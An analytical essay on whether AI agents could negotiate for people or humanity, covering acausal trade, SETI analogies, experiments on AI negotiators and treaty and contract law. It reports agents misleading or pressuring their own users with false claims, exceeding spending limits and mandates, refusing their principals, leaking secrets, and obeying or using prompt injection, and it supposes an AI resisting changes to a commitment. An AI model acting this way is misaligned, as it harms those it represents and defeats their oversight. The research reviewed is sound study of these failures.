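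Let *p* be the chance that the other side shares if we share, and *q* the chance that it shares if we don't. Sharing is worth 2 + 2*p* to us on average, and keeping is worth 3 + 2*q*. Sharing is therefore better when

*p* − *q* > ½

For exact copies, *p* is 1 and *q* is 0, so they should share. For strangers whose reasoning is unrelated to ours, *p* and *q* are equal, so we should keep everything. The argument depends entirely on how much we can infer about their choice from ours.

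Many decision theorists reject this calculation because our choice can't influence the other civilization, and whatever it does, we end up with one more unit by keeping. In their view, *p* − *q* measures evidence, which is no reason to act when the action can't cause the result. Defenders of the calculation answer that agents who use it do reliably better when they meet agents like themselves. The possibility of extraterrestrials doesn't settle this decades-old dispute.

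*Implications of ECL* discusses one version of the idea, "evidential cooperation in large worlds", which Oesterheld introduced in 2017. This version relies only on a similarity between the two sides' reasoning. In more elaborate versions, each side predicts the other in detail and does its part only if it expects the other to do the same. These versions are closer to a bargain because their terms can be specific.

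A ban on transmission would not prevent acausal trade. Gertz's proposed laws apply to transmitters, and the academy's reply clause applies to people who might use them. A civilization engaged in acausal trade sends nothing, so there would be no transmission for a telescope director to refuse or an inspector to detect. It only uses its own resources differently because of what it believes about someone it will never meet. If an AI system controlled enough resources, it could give some of them up in a supposed deal on humanity's behalf, and the only evidence of the deal might be in the system's reasoning. A rule against this would have to restrict what the AI may do with those resources or which arguments it may act on.

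### The cosmic host

In the draft manuscript *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), Nick Bostrom considers what we might owe to such distant parties. He argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more very powerful entities whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. They might be old civilizations elsewhere in an infinite universe, the operators of a simulation we live in, or a god.

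Even if the host can't reach us, it might care about what happens here and could influence us indirectly, by predicting how we will act and adjusting what it does in places we care about. Its members might also have developed shared norms, much as states have. Bostrom thinks we would have both selfish and moral reasons to respect those norms. We don't know what they are, but a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could probably work them out better than we can. The host may therefore want us to build one, provided it becomes a good "cosmic citizen".

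This proposal is uncomfortable as a form of delegation because humanity's AI would have a second principal that no human could consult. Bostrom accepts that we might not get to decide how much our own interests count. The norms could weigh civilizations by population, power, or the energy they control, and he thinks we should not insist on the scheme we find fairest. As an extreme case, he imagines an AI so devoted to the host that it would shut itself down if it concluded that the host preferred it not to exist. A developer who built such an AI would be making an enormous concession on everyone's behalf, based on an estimate of the host's preferences that nobody else could check.

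Bostrom's humility is more persuasive than his specific conclusions. Humility is also a reason to delay, since a wiser civilization could learn more about the host before deciding. He considers keeping our options open until then, and suggests that the host might be content with this. But he adds that cooperation may depend partly on ignorance, because someone who doesn't know whether they will turn out to be weak or powerful has a selfish reason to favor fair rules. A well-informed successor might discover that it was powerful and lose that reason.

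*Implications of ECL* also favors leaving most of these decisions to later generations, who will know more about what other civilizations value and will have to decide what to do with the resources of space. For now, it recommends working toward a healthy civilization that is good at philosophy, which seems worthwhile even if acausal trade turns out to be a mistake.

*Implications of ECL* warns of "commitment races", in which each side hurries to fix its position before the other does. A civilization that commits first might get better terms, but incompatible commitments can leave both sides worse off. Learning too much too soon may also do harm. In the example above, once we know for certain what the other civilization did, our choice gives us no further evidence about it, so *p* − *q* falls to zero and the reason to share disappears. *Implications of ECL* therefore suggests that it might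 be good to keep early AI systems from thinking about these subjects until they and we are more competent.

An early commitment might be impossible to undo, because a promise that can be dropped at will is of little use in predicting what its maker will do. An AI designed to keep a binding commitment might resist later attempts to change its mind. Deferring to successors is therefore safer than acting now, provided that the AI systems built in the meantime don't restrict the successors' choices.

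Skeptics think the subject is pointless because humans can't model such partners well enough to trade with them. If I imagine an alien who will reward me for building a monument, I have made up what it wants and how it will respond, and I could just as easily imagine one who hates monuments. In a real trade, each party's behavior would have to depend on an accurate prediction of the other's. Hein and Baxter's argument about prediction also supports the skeptics, since the weaker party can't foresee everything the stronger one will do.

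This objection is strong against detailed bargains, and I would say decisive for humans on their own.

This objection is weaker against the version that needs only similar reasoning, because two people can reason alike without knowing anything about each other. But that version offers no way to settle terms, and no one knows how large its effect would be. *Implications of ECL* tentatively estimates that a person's choice provides at least a tenth as much evidence about the choices of people with different values as about the choices of people who share their values. It also says it would be surprising if the argument implied that we should give the values of unknown aliens more than half the weight of our own.

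A superintelligence might model distant civilizations much better than humans can. People would then have to rely on its claims that its bargaining partner existed and that the terms were good.

### Comparisons between contact and AI

Published comparisons between first contact and advanced AI are scarce, and most are brief. The most developed proposal comes from Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. In *Policymakers Should Use the SETI Model to Prepare for AI Doomsday Scenarios*, he recommends an institute, modeled on the SETI Institute, to search for artificial general intelligence (AGI). It would seek agreement on what counts as a sign of AGI, how to test for it, and what researchers should do if they find it. Companies and universities would cooperate voluntarily, and whistleblowers could report anyone who hid a result.

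Castro chose SETI because he wanted a calm response. He considers the risks of superintelligent AI and alien invasion similar because both are hypothetical and potentially catastrophic, and he notes that the risk of invasion has never paralyzed policy on radio signals or space exploration. He objects to proposals for managing AGI before anyone knows whether it is possible. That objection is weaker now because AI has advanced far enough that few governments would want to wait for proof.

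The institute could still be useful for verification, the part of the SETI rules that works best. But unlike an astronomer, an AI company would have built and would own what it reported, and it might profit from denying that it was AGI. The SETI rules also leave open who decides on a reply, so an institute that copied them could announce that AGI existed without any say over what the AGI was allowed to do.

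In a 2017 article quoted by Centauri Dreams' *Wrestling with METI* (2017), the journalist Steven Johnson placed decisions about METI and superintelligent computers in a special class, those that might carry even a slight risk of human extinction. He called for "some novel form of global oversight" because otherwise "the gamblers will always set the agenda". This is the unilateralist's curse, which applies to AI at least as well as to METI. Johnson did not work out what the oversight would look like.

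*SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection* (Charbonneau, 2024) notes that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky likened building superhuman AI to encountering an advanced alien civilization. *Superintelligent AI in space could explain the Fermi Paradox* (Tomaswick, 2026) reports a suggestion that aliens may have left space exploration to their AI. AI agents can already steer the Allen Telescope Array in California and process its data from a single plain-language request, according to *Things That Go Beep in the Night* (Porter, 2026), a post by the chipmaker Nvidia, whose technology the array uses. Those agents help with listening, but that role does not authorize them to reply.

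Charbonneau gives a reason to be careful with such comparisons. SETI began during the Cold War, and its founders tended to imagine other civilizations facing the dangers that worried them at home. The Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovsky warned in 1965 that creating artificial intelligent beings might bring a civilization to a fatal crisis, and participants discussed AI at the first US–Soviet SETI conference in 1971. If astronomers' ideas about aliens came partly from their fears about AI, those ideas aren't independent evidence about AI. The history of who claimed the right to transmit is more useful because it records what people did.

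None of these comparisons addresses who could authorize an AI to make a deal for humanity. Hein and Baxter come closest when they propose, in a single sentence, a publicly agreed protocol for their Ambassador.

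## How AI agents bargain for people

Hein and Baxter's Ambassador is only a concept, but AI systems already negotiate for people on Earth. According to *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), Walmart began using one in 2022 to renegotiate contracts with suppliers that its human buyers could not deal with one by one.

Experiments on such systems measure skill, loyalty and staying within the mandate, which are easy to confuse. For the cyclist's lawyer, skill means getting a good settlement from the insurer. Loyalty means trying to get a good settlement for the cyclist, which includes keeping the cyclist's secrets and reporting the insurer's offers truthfully. Staying within the mandate means accepting nothing under $20,000 and finishing by the end of March. A lawyer who signs for $40,000 in April is skillful and loyal but has no authority to sign.

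### Control and results

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a negotiation people would hand over to AI. They recruited 324 people online to play three games in groups of three, and analyzed the 243 whose whole group finished. In each game, players spent nine turns trading colored chips. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had private values for the other colors, so two players could both gain from a swap. Players received their average gain as a bonus. Each game offered one kind of AI help, which players could use or ignore on any turn.

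| Kind of help | What the AI does | Would choose it again | Change in the group's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | Suggests a move, which the player can change | 44% | +0.6 points |
| Coach | Comments on a move the player has drafted | 15% | +2.6 points |
| Delegate | Makes the move, with no veto | 19% | +8.4 points |

The other 21 percent wanted no AI at all. The last column compares these groups with groups from an earlier study, which played without AI and achieved 53.7 percent of the largest gain a group could have made. The differences are in percentage points.

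People preferred the Advisor, but only the Delegate seemed to help. The paper's abstract calls the Delegate's effect significant, which is too strong. A difference that large would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time, or 10 percent after correcting for the comparison of three kinds of help. The effect is also suspiciously large. It would put the Delegate groups at about 62 percent, above the 59.5 percent reached in simulations by groups made up entirely of AI agents, even though players let the Delegate make fewer than half of their proposals.

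All three kinds of help used the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, so any difference came from how people used it. Players changed 29 percent of the offers they requested from the Advisor, more often shrinking the trade than enlarging it. After receiving the Coach's advice, they usually submitted their drafts unchanged. Haste may partly explain this, because the AI took more than ten seconds of each 60-second turn to respond, leaving less time to consider its advice.

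The Delegate did not seem to exploit the people around it. Players in Delegate games who never used it for a proposal gained about a fifth more than players in the groups without AI, and slightly more than those who did delegate. Zhu and colleagues think its offers improved the trades available to everyone. But the players who didn't delegate may have been better at the game, and this difference, too, could be due to chance. Players didn't know when they were dealing with an AI, and might have bargained more defensively if they had.

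The Advisor resembles a negotiator who brings back a draft for ratification, while the Delegate can bind its principal. Zhu and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the AI acts unless the user objects within a set time. The International Seabed Authority has a similar rule, under which a mining plan passes automatically if the Council does not decide in time. Approval by default works well for one person watching a screen, but when a large group cannot agree quickly, its disagreement is counted as consent.

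### Bargaining skill

The groups without AI came from *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). In that study, 216 people played the chip game. Groups of language models (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and groups of statistical agents written for the game then played with the same starting chips. A statistical agent starts by treating every combination of the other players' private values as possible. It discards combinations that conflict with what those players accept or refuse, then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain, based on both the profit and the chance that somebody accepts.

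Suppose a red chip is worth 90 cents to Ana and 20 cents to Ben, and a green chip is worth 50 cents to both. If Ben gives Ana six red chips for six green ones, she gains $2.40 and he gains $1.80. If she gives only four green chips, she gains $3.40 and he gains 80 cents. Both trades create a total of $4.20. People tended to propose trades of roughly equal numbers of chips, while the statistical agents asked for more chips than they offered. Other players often refused, but these agents still achieved the largest gains in every version of the game, reaching 74 percent of the maximum in the simplest.

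The language models tended to give too much away. They sometimes offered as many as five chips for one, and many of their proposals would have lost them money. GPT-4o's groups still gained about as much as the human ones, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's gained less. An accommodating negotiator can do well against others like itself, but Qian and colleagues warn that it might concede far too much to one who isn't accommodating. Their experiment did not mix the populations, so it can't show how large those concessions would be.

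Both of those models are now old, but a newer one, Gemini 2.5 Flash, failed to make even basic profitable trades when Qian and colleagues tried it. Zhu's team later wrote better instructions for the same model, and it beat the human average. A score in one of these games therefore depends on both the model and its instructions.

To isolate the effect of instructions, Vaccaro and colleagues invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write prompts for negotiating agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini. The agents played about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, an apartment lease and a job offer. Agents with warm instructions reached more deals but got less from each one. Domineering agents got more from the deals they made, but those deals had less total value for the two sides.

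The agent that claimed the most value for itself cheated, in a sense, by using prompt injection to make opponents reveal their positions. Prompt injection means hiding commands in a message so that the AI reading it obeys them. The opposing agents rated this agent among the worst to deal with. The overall winner prepared a detailed plan in private, guarded it against such tricks, and closed 81 percent of its negotiations.

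When the models differ, instructions seem to matter less. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), one AI agent bargains to buy a real consumer product from another. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) reports that buyers with a weaker agent tended to pay about 2 percent more than in an even match, and that sellers with a weaker agent lost up to 14 percent of their profit.

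Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested AI agents that traded people's real possessions. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told its AI, Claude, what they wanted to sell and buy, and their agents then traded for a week without consulting them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one that got an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

The company secretly ran the market four times. Two runs used only Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect.

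The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. They rated their deals as fair as other participants rated theirs. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The participants were volunteers from the company that makes both models, trading odds and ends with colleagues. Still, a principal who judges a negotiator by how fair the deal feels could be satisfied even when badly outmatched.

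### Loyalty to the principal

Developers train chatbots to help whoever they are talking to. A delegate spends much of its time talking to the other side, so that habit becomes a fault. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, give the example of an agent selling a used car whose owner has told it to keep her minimum price secret. The buyer asks for the lowest price she would take, and the agent answers with the figure. (Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that dispute bills by phone.)

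Li and Shi tested 13 models on situations like this, and also on harmless requests from the principal, so that an agent could not score well by refusing everything. For nine models, AI judges found a harmful failure in less than a fifth of the trials. Three models failed more than half the time, almost always because they refused their own principal. On new test items, GPT-5 failed 93 percent of the time. Newer models were not reliably more loyal. Qwen3-32B was in the better group and the newer Qwen3.5-27B was in the worse one.

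Li and Shi tried two fixes, a set of loyalty rules and extra training for smaller models. With both, agents that leaked less also refused more. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tried the same rules on a different model and found a similar tradeoff. The agent broke fewer duties, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59 to 26 percent.

Liu also measured how much leaks reduce an agent's gains. His benchmark has agents bargain against a scripted opponent over matters such as refunds, medical bills and rental deposits. A simple rule-based agent that kept its secrets captured 70 percent of the available gain, but when Liu added one sentence revealing the worst terms its principal would accept, the gain fell to zero. The script makes the opponent offer exactly those terms and hold to them, which is harsher than most current AI opponents. Across 17 models with publicly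 available weights, agents revealed their principal's limit in 2 to 80 percent of negotiations. They also obeyed hidden commands from the other side in 5 to 57 percent of the cases that contained them. One agent handed over its principal's passport number and home address because a message claimed that a compliance check required them.

An opponent can turn an agent against its principal without extracting any secrets from it. *Loyal Agents* (2026) has a benchmark of 10,298 cases, some of which involve outside influence on the advice an agent gives its principal about investments or purchases. An envoy that spent decades with another civilization would be at risk of both revealing secrets and being turned.

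An agent can also mislead its principal without help from the other side. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. The agent either worked alone from written instructions or could consult a user, played by another AI, who had to consent to the final deal.

Agents that could consult a user earned 13.7 percent more on average than agents without one, and about half of this gain came from the opening conversation. A user who only replied with phrases like "I'll leave it to you" did not raise earnings.

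But in 14.3 percent of games the agent misled or pressured its own user. One agent pushed its user to accept a price by falsely claiming that the seller had refused to go lower. Another promised its user a counteroffer, accepted the other side's terms instead, and blamed "the system". The rate of misconduct toward the other side roughly doubled when a user was present, from 2.6 to 5.5 percent. The 14.3 percent has no similar baseline, because an agent working alone has no user to mislead.

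Claude Haiku 4.5 misled or pressured its user in half of its games, Claude Sonnet 5 in 16 percent, and GPT-5.6 Terra in under 2 percent. Another GPT-5.6 model judged the transcripts and may have been lenient toward Terra, though probably not by enough to explain so wide a gap. Newer models seem to do better on this measure, and the strongest ones on sale in late 2026 are newer than any in these experiments, but nobody has shown that the problem disappears.

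These results weaken the case for ratification as a safeguard. Polk and the Senate could read the treaty Trist had signed before deciding whether to approve it, but the users in Pan's experiment saw only their agents' reports of the negotiation. Someone who consents on the basis of a false report has not really approved the deal. Checking the price would not have exposed the misbehavior, because agents that misbehaved earned no more or less than the others. To detect it, a principal would have to read the transcripts or have someone independent read them.

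### Staying within the mandate

Stanford HAI describes a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually sold for about $1,000. The buyer's AI agent negotiated a discount and bought the phone for $900. The agent had some skill, and nothing suggests it was working for the seller, but it spent $400 more than the buyer had authorized. The example does not settle whether the law would hold the buyer to the purchase.

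Liu tested mandates more systematically. Each agent had a range of offers it could accept alone, a range it had to ask about first, and a limit it could not go below. For example, an agent seeking a refund might be free to accept $180, required to ask before accepting $160, and forbidden to accept $140. Asking took only one turn. Depending on the model, agents acted without a required approval in 2 to 23 percent of negotiations and went below the limit in 1 to 26 percent. Across all models, 48 percent of agreements involved at least one breach of duty, counting leaks as well as unauthorized deals. Even the best model breached a duty in 18 percent of its agreements.

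In some of the negotiations, the principal raised the minimum partway through. Of the agreements that followed, 13 percent met the old minimum but not the new one. Trist did something similar in Mexico when he signed a treaty that satisfied his first instructions after Polk had recalled him. Both kinds of agreement were unauthorized, though Trist knew what he was doing and a language model may just have lost track.

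An agent can also overstate how strict its mandate is. In Pan's experiment, one user called a figure "a strong target, not a hard minimum", and the agent told the other side it was "non-negotiable". Agents turned flexible preferences into fixed demands in 17 percent of negotiations with a user present, compared with 3 percent when they worked from written instructions. This barely affected what they earned. An agent negotiating for humanity could turn a mild preference into an ultimatum that nobody had authorized.

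Staying within the mandate is the easiest of the three qualities to enforce from outside. Liu added a software check to one model that blocked any binding step without the necessary approval, and it eliminated nearly all unauthorized agreements. It didn't prevent leaks, because it didn't read the agent's messages. A principal therefore doesn't have to trust an agent to respect a spending limit if the agent can't complete a purchase without the software. Software can check a spending limit because a price is a number, but it can't test whether a promise to another civilization is "in the interests of all countries", as the Outer Space Treaty requires of space exploration, until somebody has decided what those interests are.

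Liu did not test the strongest commercial models, which may do better. He found that larger models were not significantly more reliable at keeping their duties than smaller ones from the same family. Agents that closed more deals tended to be more faithful overall, but a deal by itself is poor evidence that the agent followed its instructions.

### Principals who disagree

Each of these experiments has a principal whose wishes somebody could write down. Researchers can calculate the largest possible gain in the chip game because they set the chips' values. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares agents bargaining over supply contracts with the best play that game theory predicts, which also requires knowing what each side stands to gain. Zhu and colleagues cite an AI system that in 2022 reached human-level play in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances in ordinary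 language. Diplomacy looks more like world politics than the other games do, but its rules still specify who has won.

Real preferences are harder to learn, even for small things. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about their reading tastes, and had an agent trade for them. They also ranked ten books so researchers could check how well the agents predicted their preferences. The agents ordered pairs of books the same way as their person 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The agents traded competently, and the market fell short mainly because they had learned too little about the people they represented.

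Longer interviews would help an AI learn what people want, and it could interview far more people than any committee of diplomats could. It might eventually learn enough this way, but disagreement would still be an obstacle, and the interviews would reveal how much people disagree.

Total gain is a fairly good measure of success in the chip game because players can refuse any trade that would make them worse off. If a delegate promised that humanity would never settle a certain planet, people who objected could not opt out. The promise might produce a large total benefit while harming a billion people. A more skillful negotiator could make such deals more efficiently, but that skill would not settle whether the benefit justifies the harm.

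Loyalty also becomes unclear when an agent represents groups that disagree. Each agent in these tests had one principal, so a judge could tell whose secrets the agent should keep and whose wishes it should follow. Suppose instead that an agent represents three groups of equal size that disagree about what Earth should offer another civilization. The first prefers sharing science to sharing art, and art to nothing. The second prefers art to nothing, and nothing to science. The third would rather share nothing, but it prefers science to art so that Earth gets something useful in return.

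Two-thirds of these people prefer science to art, two-thirds prefer art to nothing, and two-thirds prefer nothing to science. Whatever the agent puts in the draft, a majority would prefer something else. The other side could propose replacing nothing with art, then art with science, then science with nothing, and ask for a small concession each time. A majority would approve each step if its members valued the change more than the concession. Humanity would then be back where it started after making three concessions, even though the agent had consulted its principals faithfully and never exceeded its authority.

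## Whether law lets an AI agree for its principal

The AI agent that paid $900 for an iPhone disobeyed its owner, who wanted to spend $500, but the owner may still have to pay. Lawyers have long had to work out when an agreement binds someone who did not make it. They usually care less about what that person privately wanted than about what the other side had reason to believe.

### Contracts made by software

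The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) drafts model laws for countries to enact. It adopted one on automated contracting in July 2024 and later published the text with an official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). The UN General Assembly's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), a resolution passed without a vote, recommends the text to all states, but the model law has legal force only in countries that have enacted it.

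The model law covers any computer system that can act without a person reviewing what it does, including systems with unpredictable output. Under Article 5, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract merely because no human looked at it. Under Article 7, if the two sides have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose act it was, they follow it. Otherwise, the act belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the result surprised them. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft of standard terms for companies that contract through automated systems, which the European Law Institute has not yet approved.

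The law never treats an act as the AI's own. UNCITRAL treats automated systems as tools with "no independent will or legal personality", and it avoided calling their outputs "decisions" so as not to suggest otherwise. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) recounts how the judge treated the chatbot as part of the airline's own digital infrastructure and held the airline responsible.

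To identify the user, a court could consider who deployed the system, who controlled it, who benefited, what the contract was for and what is customary in the trade. Suppose a company launched an AI that offered deals "on behalf of humanity". Everyone might benefit from a deal, but the company deployed and controlled the system, so the deal would probably be the company's. Whether the company was acting for anybody else would depend on the ordinary law of agency, which the model law does not change.

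Article 7 only identifies whose act it is, so that person might still escape the contract under other rules, such as those on mistake. UNCITRAL also offers countries an optional rule for unexpected acts, Article 8. It prevents the other side from relying on an act that the user could not reasonably have expected, if the other side knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. The rule is optional because existing law may already cover such cases, and some of the people involved thought a special rule could interfere with that law.

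In the iPhone example, Article 8 would probably not help the buyer. The seller received a little less than the usual price and had no reason to suspect anything was wrong. If the agent had mentioned the $500 limit while haggling, the seller should have realized that the buyer did not expect to pay $900. The buyer could then refuse to pay, provided she could not reasonably have expected the overspending.

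That condition may get harder to meet as people learn more about AI agents. In Liu's tests, some models broke fixed limits much more often than others. Someone who had read those results and still used one of the worse models would struggle to argue that a breach was unforeseeable. This seems fair between two companies, since the one that chose the agent should bear the risk, but it is harsher on consumers, who may not understand what they have read. A seller who planted a hidden command to make the agent overspend should not benefit from this, and fraud law would probably prevent it even where Article 8 did not.

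### Who can sign for a state

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) applies only to written agreements between states. An agreement with another civilization would fall outside it, although Article 3 allows that agreements with other parties may have legal force on some other basis. The Convention is still useful here because it has well-developed rules on how one person's signature can commit millions of others.

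Article 2 defines full powers as a document in which a state's competent authority names "a person or persons" to represent the state. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966), on which governments based the convention, had only "a person". The plural allowed for several delegates, and presumably nobody was considering machines. On an ordinary reading, an AI cannot hold full powers because it is not legally a person.

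A government could easily get around this by letting an AI negotiate and having a human sign. Article 11 might offer another route, since states may express their consent by "any other means if so agreed". Two governments could sign an ordinary treaty letting their AI systems set fishing quotas each year within fixed limits. The systems would then fill in the details of a commitment people had already made.

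Under Article 7, a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can perform every step in making a treaty without a document granting full powers. An ambassador can settle the wording of a treaty with the host country but needs full powers to consent to it. Under these rules, David Erskine, whose government disowned his 1809 agreement with the United States, could have agreed on a text in Washington without binding Britain.

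If someone without authority signs anyway, Article 8 gives the act no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. The commission's commentary on the *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* gives some examples. In 1908 the US minister to Romania signed two conventions, one with no authority and the other with authority he had obtained by letting his government think he would sign a quite different treaty. In 1951 a delegate signed a convention on the naming of cheeses for both Norway and Sweden, although apparently only Norway had authorized him. All three conventions required ratification, and the governments ratified them. A state can also confirm an unauthorized act by its behavior, for example by claiming its own rights under the treaty.

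### An AI gives away too much cod

Suppose Iceland uses an AI to negotiate a fishing treaty with Norway and tells it to give up no more than 10,000 tons of cod a year, but the AI agrees to 15,000. Whether the treaty binds Iceland depends mostly on what the humans do after the AI agrees.

| What happened | Does the treaty bind Iceland? |
|---|---|
| The AI sent an acceptance and no authorized person signed | No, unless Iceland later confirms it |
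| The foreign minister signed without noticing the figure | Almost certainly |
| An envoy signed whose authority stopped at 10,000 tons, but Iceland had not told Norway about the limit | Yes |
| The same envoy signed after Iceland had notified Norway of the limit | Iceland can challenge its consent |
| An envoy signed subject to ratification | Not until Iceland ratifies |

Iceland cannot rely on the AI's instructions once its foreign minister has signed, because her authority comes from her office. Iceland could plead error, but Article 48 bars that plea if the state contributed to the error by its own conduct. Signing a treaty without checking the main number would probably count as such conduct.

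Under Article 47, a state whose envoy exceeds a limit on their authority cannot use that limit to escape a treaty unless it told the other negotiating states about the limit before the envoy gave consent. Even if it did, the treaty remains valid unless the state objects. Under Article 45, it loses the right to object if it learns that the envoy exceeded the limit and carries on as though the treaty were valid.

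Suppose Norway was never notified of the limit, but its negotiators got the AI to reveal it. Article 47 requires notification, so on a literal reading Norway's knowledge of the limit is not enough and the treaty still binds Iceland. In a contract under UNCITRAL's optional rule, that knowledge would count against Norway. Iceland could appeal to good faith, or argue that its own AI had notified Norway by leaking the figure, but it would be unwise to depend on either argument.

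The rule lets states rely on each other's representatives, though it looks harsh. The commission argued at length about a similar problem, whether a state can escape a treaty that its government concluded in breach of its own constitution. In 1951 it adopted an article that made the validity of a state's consent depend on its constitution. Every government would then have had to study the other side's constitutional law or risk finding the treaty void, and even lawyers in the country concerned might have disagreed about what its constitution required. Article 46 now lets a state escape only if the breach was obvious and concerned a rule of fundamental importance. A country worried about AI could therefore put a rule in its constitution that only a human may consent to a treaty, and make sure that other governments knew about it.

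Notifying Norway of the limit would also reveal how much cod Iceland would give up. Iceland could instead notify Norway that every agreement needs ratification, which protects Iceland without revealing that amount. Signing subject to ratification still has some legal effect, because Article 18 forbids a signatory to defeat the treaty's purpose before it has made clear that it will not join. Iceland could not, for example, catch all the cod while its parliament considered ratification.

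### Threats and tampering

The Vienna Convention is stricter about coercion than about exceeded authority. Under Article 51, consent has no legal effect if another party obtained it by threatening the representative. Article 52 makes a treaty void if someone obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. The commission wanted such treaties to be void in every part, whatever the victim did afterward, so that the victim could freely decide its future relations with the state that coerced it.

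These rules fit an AI delegate badly. Article 51 is written for a representative who can be frightened, but Norway would not need to frighten an AI if it could plant a command that the AI obeyed. Planting a command looks more like fraud, under Article 49, than coercion. Fraud also lets the victim reject the treaty, but the victim can lose that right by going along with the treaty. Tampering with an AI might therefore have milder legal consequences than threatening an ambassador, even though it could give the other side more control. Governments that wanted to use AI negotiators could fix this by agreeing beforehand to treat tampering as coercion.

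Even the strict rule might help little in dealing with another civilization. Earth could declare void a promise it had made under threat, but doing so would not remove the threat.

### Checking an agent's authority

Both bodies of law leave the other side to judge whether a delegate has authority, often from appearances. South and colleagues propose a way to check, which they call authenticated delegation. It would show the other side that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and what that person has allowed the agent to do.

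The proposal extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, which already let people log in to one website through another or allow a calendar app to read their flight bookings. The agent would carry three digital documents, called tokens:

- An ID token identifies the user. A company such as Google issues it after the user logs in.
- An agent-ID token identifies the AI agent, and can describe its abilities and known limitations.
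- A delegation token, which the user signs, links that user to that agent. It lists what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where to check whether the user has revoked it.

Suppose the iPhone buyer had given her agent a delegation token for purchases of up to $500. The seller's system would check the signatures with the company that issued the ID token and confirm that the delegation token referred to this user and this agent and was still valid. It would then compare the price with the limit and refuse the $900 sale. If the seller also used an AI agent, the buyer's agent could check that agent's authority in the same way.

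A token that shows the AI's spending limit would make many of the legal disputes easier. A seller who checked the token would know the limit, and one who could have checked but didn't would struggle to claim ignorance. South and colleagues point to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted. Under the Act, if two parties agree on a security procedure and one fails to use it, the other may be able to avoid being bound by an error that the procedure would have caught. But the token also shows the seller how much the buyer can pay. The buyer could set the limit somewhat above what she hopes to pay, or have the system answer only whether a particular price is allowed. With the second option, a patient seller could still find the limit by asking about one price after another.

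The limits also have to be precise enough for a computer to enforce. South and colleagues propose that users describe the limits in ordinary language, an AI translate them into formal rules, and the users approve the result. They acknowledge that the translation may be wrong, that people stop reading approval requests when they get too many, and that old instructions may no longer fit the situation. This process works well for a spending cap but probably would not for an instruction like "Do not offend anyone."

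A valid delegation token proves that a particular person granted authority, but not that the person had that authority. A notary can confirm that I signed a document authorizing an agent to sell my neighbor's house. Even if the agent is the one I named and the sale is within the scope I wrote down, the document doesn't give the agent the right to sell the house, because I don't own it.

When a customer uses OAuth to let an app manage their airline bookings, the airline can confirm their right to grant that access because it already knows whose bookings they are. A land buyer can check a public register to see who owns the land. If the head of an AI company signed a token that allowed its system to "negotiate for humanity", a counterparty could verify everything about the token except the signer's authority to grant that permission, because there is no register of who may act for humanity.

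### Who could sign for humanity

Governments could come closest to authorizing a negotiator for humanity by all giving full powers to the same person. The delegate at the cheese convention signed for two countries, and the Vienna Convention does not prevent one person from representing all 193 members of the United Nations. Each government would grant only the authority it already had and would have its own rules about ratification. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented, so the delegate could not bind a government that refused to take part. The delegate would also have no better claim to represent people whose governments ignore them than those governments have.

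No existing body can grant this authority by itself. The International Seabed Authority acts for mankind, but only over minerals. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence on AI's capabilities and risks without prescribing policy, and the dialogue is a forum for governments and others to discuss cooperation. Neither has a mandate to negotiate for humanity or to authorize anyone else to do so, though the dialogue would be a reasonable place to raise the subject.

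In the most recent initiative, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations on November 30, 2026, to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He said he would seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, when Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of major economies. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home.

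According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the compact would have four parts. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and is kept from bad actors.

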